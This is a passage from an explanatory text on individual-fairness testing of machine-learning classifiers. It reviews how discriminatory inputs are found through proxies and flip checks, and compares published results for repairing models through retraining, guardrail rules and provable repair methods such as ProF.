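In 2016, the software for Amazon's same-day delivery service left out minority neighbourhoods, often when it included every surrounding neighbourhood. According to Galhotra and colleagues, the software did not use race explicitly, but its decisions correlated with race because other inputs did. Amazon reversed course within days of the public criticism. Measuring apparent group discrimination on the actual population would have shown the problem before launch, but this requires a record of each person's race or the make-up of their neighbourhood, which the model itself does not need.

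A tester can also treat the proxy as a protected attribute. Flipping the postcode in the toy model exposes the same 19 combinations of income and savings as before. This works only if the tester already suspects postcodes, and somebody must then decide whether the difference between north and south is legitimate. To help testers find proxies, Yu and colleagues plot how each column relates to the protected attribute, which shows that "husband" and "wife" are proxies for sex.

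Networks that do receive the protected attribute can have the same problem. If a census model predicts higher incomes for husbands than for wives but ignores the sex column, everybody passes the flip check. Changing the relationship along with the sex would reveal the difference. At least some of the 14 cases that the flip check missed in Yu's test are probably of this kind.

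## Retraining a model on the inputs found

A developer can use discriminatory instances to repair the model, usually by adding some of them to the training data and retraining. The developer then estimates the density of discriminatory instances again. Udeshi and colleagues point out that retraining also requires the original training data, because the generated inputs alone cannot train a model from scratch. Outside auditors usually lack that data, so they cannot retrain the model on the instances they find.

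### How Aequitas decides how much to add

Aequitas tries larger and larger additions until one fails to help. In the first round it picks a random percentage between 1 and 2, in the second between 2 and 4, in the third between 4 and 8, and so on. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the discriminatory instances, equal in size to that percentage of the training set.
2. Train a new model on the original data plus the sample.
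3. Estimate the density of the new model and of the best model so far, by random sampling.
4. If the new model's density is lower, keep it and start the next round. Otherwise stop.

The loop also stops when the percentage passes 100, so it runs for at most seven rounds. Each round starts again from the original data, so additions do not accumulate.

The published algorithm guarantees only that the estimated density of discriminatory inputs will not rise, although Udeshi and colleagues write that the procedure guarantees a reduction. If the first addition to the training data does not lower the estimate, the loop ends and returns the original model. One unlucky sample can also end the search before it reaches an amount of added data that would have worked.

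They expect that adding every discriminatory input to the training set would fail, because the inputs do not follow the distribution of the real data. On the support vector machine designed to be fair, Aequitas generated about 251,000 discriminatory inputs, counting any repeats, while the training set had about 32,000 rows. Adding them all would mean that 89% of the rows described invented people.

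### Which label is right?

Each input added to the training data needs a label. The model predicts different labels for the two members of each pair, so retraining on its predictions would reinforce the discrimination. Both members need the same label, but the flip check cannot determine which one.

In the toy model, the discriminatory applicants have income and savings that total 8 or 9. If the developer labels them all "approve", a retrained model would learn a threshold of 8 for everyone and approve 64% of the domain. If the developer labels them all "reject", it would learn a threshold of 10 and approve 45%. Either choice removes every discriminatory instance, but the bank makes more loans under the first.

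Udeshi and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs by majority vote among several classifiers, though they treat labelling as outside the scope of their work. If the vote is taken separately for each member of a pair, the two can still receive different labels. Suppose three classifiers have approval thresholds of 10, 10 and 9 for group 0, and 8, 9 and 9 for group 1. For an applicant with a sum of 9, the vote is two to one to reject in group 0 and unanimous to approve in group 1. To avoid this, the developer would have to pool the votes for both members, but classifiers trained on the same biased data may still share its bias.

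Changing a few training labels can change a model's decision about a person. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) rank the training rows by their likely influence on one person's prediction. They then flip the labels of the top-ranked rows, adding one row each time, and retrain until the prediction changes. In tests on over 1,100 cases from seven datasets, the method flipped only a small subset of the labels. Retraining on generated instances adds thousands of labels at once, so poorly chosen labels could change decisions for people whom the original model treated consistently.

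### Results for Aequitas and ADF

Udeshi and colleagues retrained their six census classifiers, with gender as the protected attribute.

| Classifier | Density before | Density after | Reduction | Rows added, as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.86% | 2.89% | 25.2% | 15.6% |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.33% | 0.12% | 63.5% | 26.9% |
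| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.28% | 30.1% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 6.68% | 24.5% | 32.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.027% | 94.4% | 10.6% |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 6.06% | 21.6% | 28.3% |

Retraining reduces the share of discriminatory inputs by 43.2% on average, with added rows averaging 22.9% of the training set. The median reduction is only 28%, as the decision tree and the standard support vector machine raise the average. For the neural network, the 95% confidence interval falls from 0.36%–0.42% before retraining to 0.27%–0.29% after. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real, but about seven in ten of the discriminatory inputs remain. The intervals for the standard support vector machine meet at 0.14%, so its 63.5% reduction is very uncertain.

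Zhang and colleagues retrained their six-layer networks on a random 5% of the generated instances and averaged the results over five repeats. They estimated density from random inputs.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Before | After, with Aequitas's instances | After, with SG's | After, with ADF's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 10.88% | 4.03% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| Census Income, race | 9.75% | 7.05% | 6.89% | 6.15% |
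| Census Income, gender | 3.14% | 2.33% | 1.90% | 1.65% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.60% | 1.68% | 2.04% | 1.19% |
| German Credit, age | 27.93% | 13.91% | 13.19% | 12.05% |
| German Credit, gender | 7.68% | 4.58% | 4.66% | 3.93% |

Retraining on ADF's instances cut the density of discriminatory inputs by 57.2% on average, compared with 49.1% for SG's and 45.1% for Aequitas's. ADF's reduction was the largest on every task. On average, ADF found about 25 times as many instances as Aequitas, but its reduction was only about 1.3 times as large.

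If the 5% refers to each tool's own total from the main comparison, the tools added very different amounts of data. For age on Census Income, ADF would have added about 12,800 rows and Aequitas about 300. Those 300 rows, less than 1% of the training set, would have cut density by 63%, a surprisingly large effect. Neither team reports a control model retrained on the original data alone. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a fall on all six tasks, but a control would show how much they contribute to each fall.

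### A second test of the same tools

Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same amount of added data for each tool. They added instances equal to 30% of the original dataset and averaged five runs. The table compares the fall in density among random inputs on five of the six tasks that both teams tested.

| Dataset and protected attribute | ADF's instances, tested by Zhang and colleagues | ADF's instances, tested by Xiao and colleagues | LIMI's instances, tested by Xiao and colleagues |
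|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 79% | 17% | 45% |
| Census Income, race | 37% | 10% | 65% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 74% | 5% | 49% |
| German Credit, age | 57% | 12% | 30% |
| German Credit, gender | 49% | 14% | 21% |

ADF's instances helped much less in the second test. On Census Income with age protected, the two networks started from almost the same density, and the amounts of added data were probably similar. Differences in how the teams labelled the new rows or trained the networks could explain the gap, but the published results do not show whether they do. The 57.2% may therefore not be close to what another developer would get.

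Xiao and colleagues report that, across all their tasks, retraining on LIMI's instances cut the density of discriminatory instances by 45.7% among random inputs and by 32.8% among the rows of the dataset. Their ratios imply reductions of about 15% on both measures for NeuronFair's instances, and about 6% and 9% for ExpGA's. They attribute LIMI's larger reductions to its more realistic inputs. Variety may also matter, because LIMI's instances do not cluster around seeds.

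### Do more instances help?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that retraining improves fairness more when the instances are more numerous and more diverse. Their direct evidence comes from two text tasks, on which they retrained models with instances from four versions of the search. Results from the best and worst versions differed by about four points on one task and five on the other. ADF's paired search usually finds more instances than the plain attack it builds on, but retraining on its instances did 0.8 points better on one task and 0.5 points worse on the other.

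The experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows that the choice of instances matters even when the number is the same. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* also favours varied starting points, and reports that training with its method left 29% fewer discriminatory instances than the previous best. None of these experiments varies the number of added rows while keeping their source fixed, a comparison developers would need to decide how many rows to add.

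### New inputs and old ones

Uniform random inputs are a demanding test of retraining because they do not depend on the tool that produced the training rows. But some of them describe people who could not exist, so a fall in the discriminatory share of random inputs can overstate the benefit to real people. In the Xiao experiment on Census Income with age protected, retraining on ADF's instances cut that share by 17% but cut the discriminatory share of real rows by only 5%.

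Random words do not make meaningful sentences, so Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained text classifiers on a new set of discriminatory comments, which they produced by running ADF on the test data. The set averaged 155,690 comments per task, and the classifiers treated an average of 60.2% of them consistently, with a range from 40.4% to 72.4%.

This measure counts only the old failures that disappear. Suppose retraining shifted the toy model's thresholds from 10 and 8 to 12 and 10. Combinations with sums of 8 and 9 would no longer be discriminatory, so the score would be 100%. But the 17 combinations with sums of 10 and 11 would become discriminatory, so density would fall only from 19% to 17%. The fresh comments also come from the same generator as the training rows, so they may miss problems that ADF tends not to find.

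The same caution applies to Fan and colleagues' report that more than 97% of the original discriminatory samples were no longer biased after retraining on ExpGA's instances. For tabular data, they added instances equal to 10% of the dataset. *Fairness Invariants* reports that retraining 12 Census Income networks with ExpGA's instances reduced the total count of discriminatory instances by 21% on average, but the count rose on three networks.

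Zhang and colleagues also compared retraining on text with *certified training*, which computes a limit on how far any permitted word change can move the output and trains the network to keep that limit small. Certified training made 61.0% of the fresh comments consistent on average, almost the same as retraining. The results differed between two types of recurrent network: retraining did better on six of the eight tasks with LSTM networks, while certified training did better on seven of the eight with GRU networks. Certified training doesn't require a search, but developers still need a search to measure the original problem.

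### Accuracy and group fairness

Neither Udeshi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of their retrained models alongside these reductions. A model can have a lower density of discriminatory inputs and still be useless, for example if it rejects everybody. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy and found that it fell by less than 1% on average.

Retraining went much worse in the *Fairness Invariants* experiments, which covered 44 combinations of network and testing tool. In eight of these, the retrained network had an F1 score of 0.00, meaning it correctly identified almost none of the people with the less common outcome, such as a high income. On Bank Marketing, retraining with THEMIS's instances cut accuracy from about 90% to 15%, 23% and 57% on three of the eight networks. It also raised the number of discriminatory instances in 15 of the 20 networks tested with THEMIS.

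The counts for the collapsed networks are suspect. A network that gives everyone the same answer has no discriminatory instances, yet the paper lists 11,208 or 11,209 for four of them. The collapse in accuracy is clearer evidence than these counts.

Group fairness can get worse while individual fairness improves. In the version of the toy model where ten of the 19 discriminatory combinations favour group 1 and nine favour group 0, the approval rates are 55% for group 1 and 54% for group 0. If retraining fixes only the ten, by rejecting those applicants whichever group they are in, density falls from 19% to 9%, but the gap in approval rates grows from one percentage point to nine.

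On real data, Xiao and colleagues found that retraining on LIMI's instances narrowed the gap in favourable predictions between groups by about 10% on average. On Bank Marketing, however, the gap grew from 0.23 to 0.29 after retraining on SG's instances and to 0.28 after retraining on ExpGA's.

*Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022) found that methods designed to improve group fairness can worsen individual fairness. Reweighing, which changes how much each training row counts, improved group fairness for every combination of model and attribute but increased individual discrimination for eight of them. Du and Chen cite earlier work in which the two kinds of fairness are correlated. Neither the conflict nor the correlation holds for every model, so a developer has to measure both kinds of fairness.

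### Rules that withhold a decision

*Fairness Invariants* proposes an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. An *invariant* is a condition that should always hold, and here it is that both members of a pair receive the same outcome. Its tool, Remi, learns where the condition fails:

1. Run the flip check on many inputs and label each one "fair" or "unfair".
2. Train a decision tree to predict these labels.
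3. Turn the branches that lead mostly to unfair inputs into rules.
4. When a new applicant matches a rule, withhold the automatic decision and send the case to a person.

Remi's tree explains disagreement between two outcomes, whereas AFT's tree imitates the model's decisions. For a simple program that predicts reoffending, Remi found one rule, "age at most 20.5 and at most 3.5 prior offences", that covered all 206 discriminatory instances. Using the rule as a guardrail removed all of them without blocking anyone unnecessarily.

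In other cases, the rules withheld more harmless decisions. On a hiring program, they cut discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2 but also withheld 2,670 decisions that were not discriminatory. On one Census network tested with THEMIS, they prevented 3,062 unfair outcomes and blocked 1,323 harmless ones, so about 30% of the referrals were unnecessary. Each referral also needs a reviewer, who may discriminate too.

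Remi cut the number of discriminatory instances on the Census networks by 42% to 56% when THEMIS supplied them and by 87% to 95% when LIMI did. Most of this difference comes from the starting counts. On the first network, THEMIS supplied 7,173 instances and LIMI supplied 38,049, but between 4,100 and 4,300 remained in both cases. The rules cover only regions that the search reached, and they may need updating when the model or its users change.

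### Repairs that come with a guarantee

Solvers can supply better counterexamples for retraining. *FETA* (2022) retrains on violations that a solver finds, and reports fewer violations on every dataset with a negligible loss of accuracy. Retraining still does not guarantee fairness for every input, so *FETA* adds a second step that enforces fairness when the network makes a prediction. This step reduced accuracy by up to 8.3% on the original networks, compared with 1.5% after retraining.

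*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds individual fairness into training from the start, with a small loss of accuracy. It argues that guaranteeing fairness only around individual inputs is not enough. On a law school dataset, a model trained with an earlier method that gives such local guarantees treated 51.1% of test cases fairly, up from 25.6% after ordinary training.

Other methods edit the trained network. Monjezi and colleagues, for example, held the output of single neurons constant. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, object that both retraining and such edits can fail to fix even the pairs used for the repair. Their tool, ProF, first computes limits on the values that reach the network's last layer for every version of a person, and adjusts the earlier layers to bring those limits closer together. A solver then changes the last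 layer until every version of that person provably gets the same label.

The toy model approves an input if the score a + b + 2g − 10 is at least 0. When a + b = 8, the score is −2 for group 0 and 0 for group 1, so the labels differ. Reducing the weight on group from 2 to 1 changes the scores to −2 and −1, so the model rejects both groups. Under ProF's definition, a repair succeeds as long as the labels agree, so the developer does not have to choose a label in advance.

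That guarantee covers only the people in the repair set. In the toy model, applicants with a sum of 9 would still score −1 and 0 after the change and get different labels. Ma and colleagues measured how much the repair reduced discrimination beyond the repair set on four datasets. Discrimination fell by 95.9% on average across the full datasets and by 93.2% across the input domain, compared with 71.4% and 72.7% for the best earlier repair method. ProF needs access to the network's weights, and a small set of training data to preserve accuracy.
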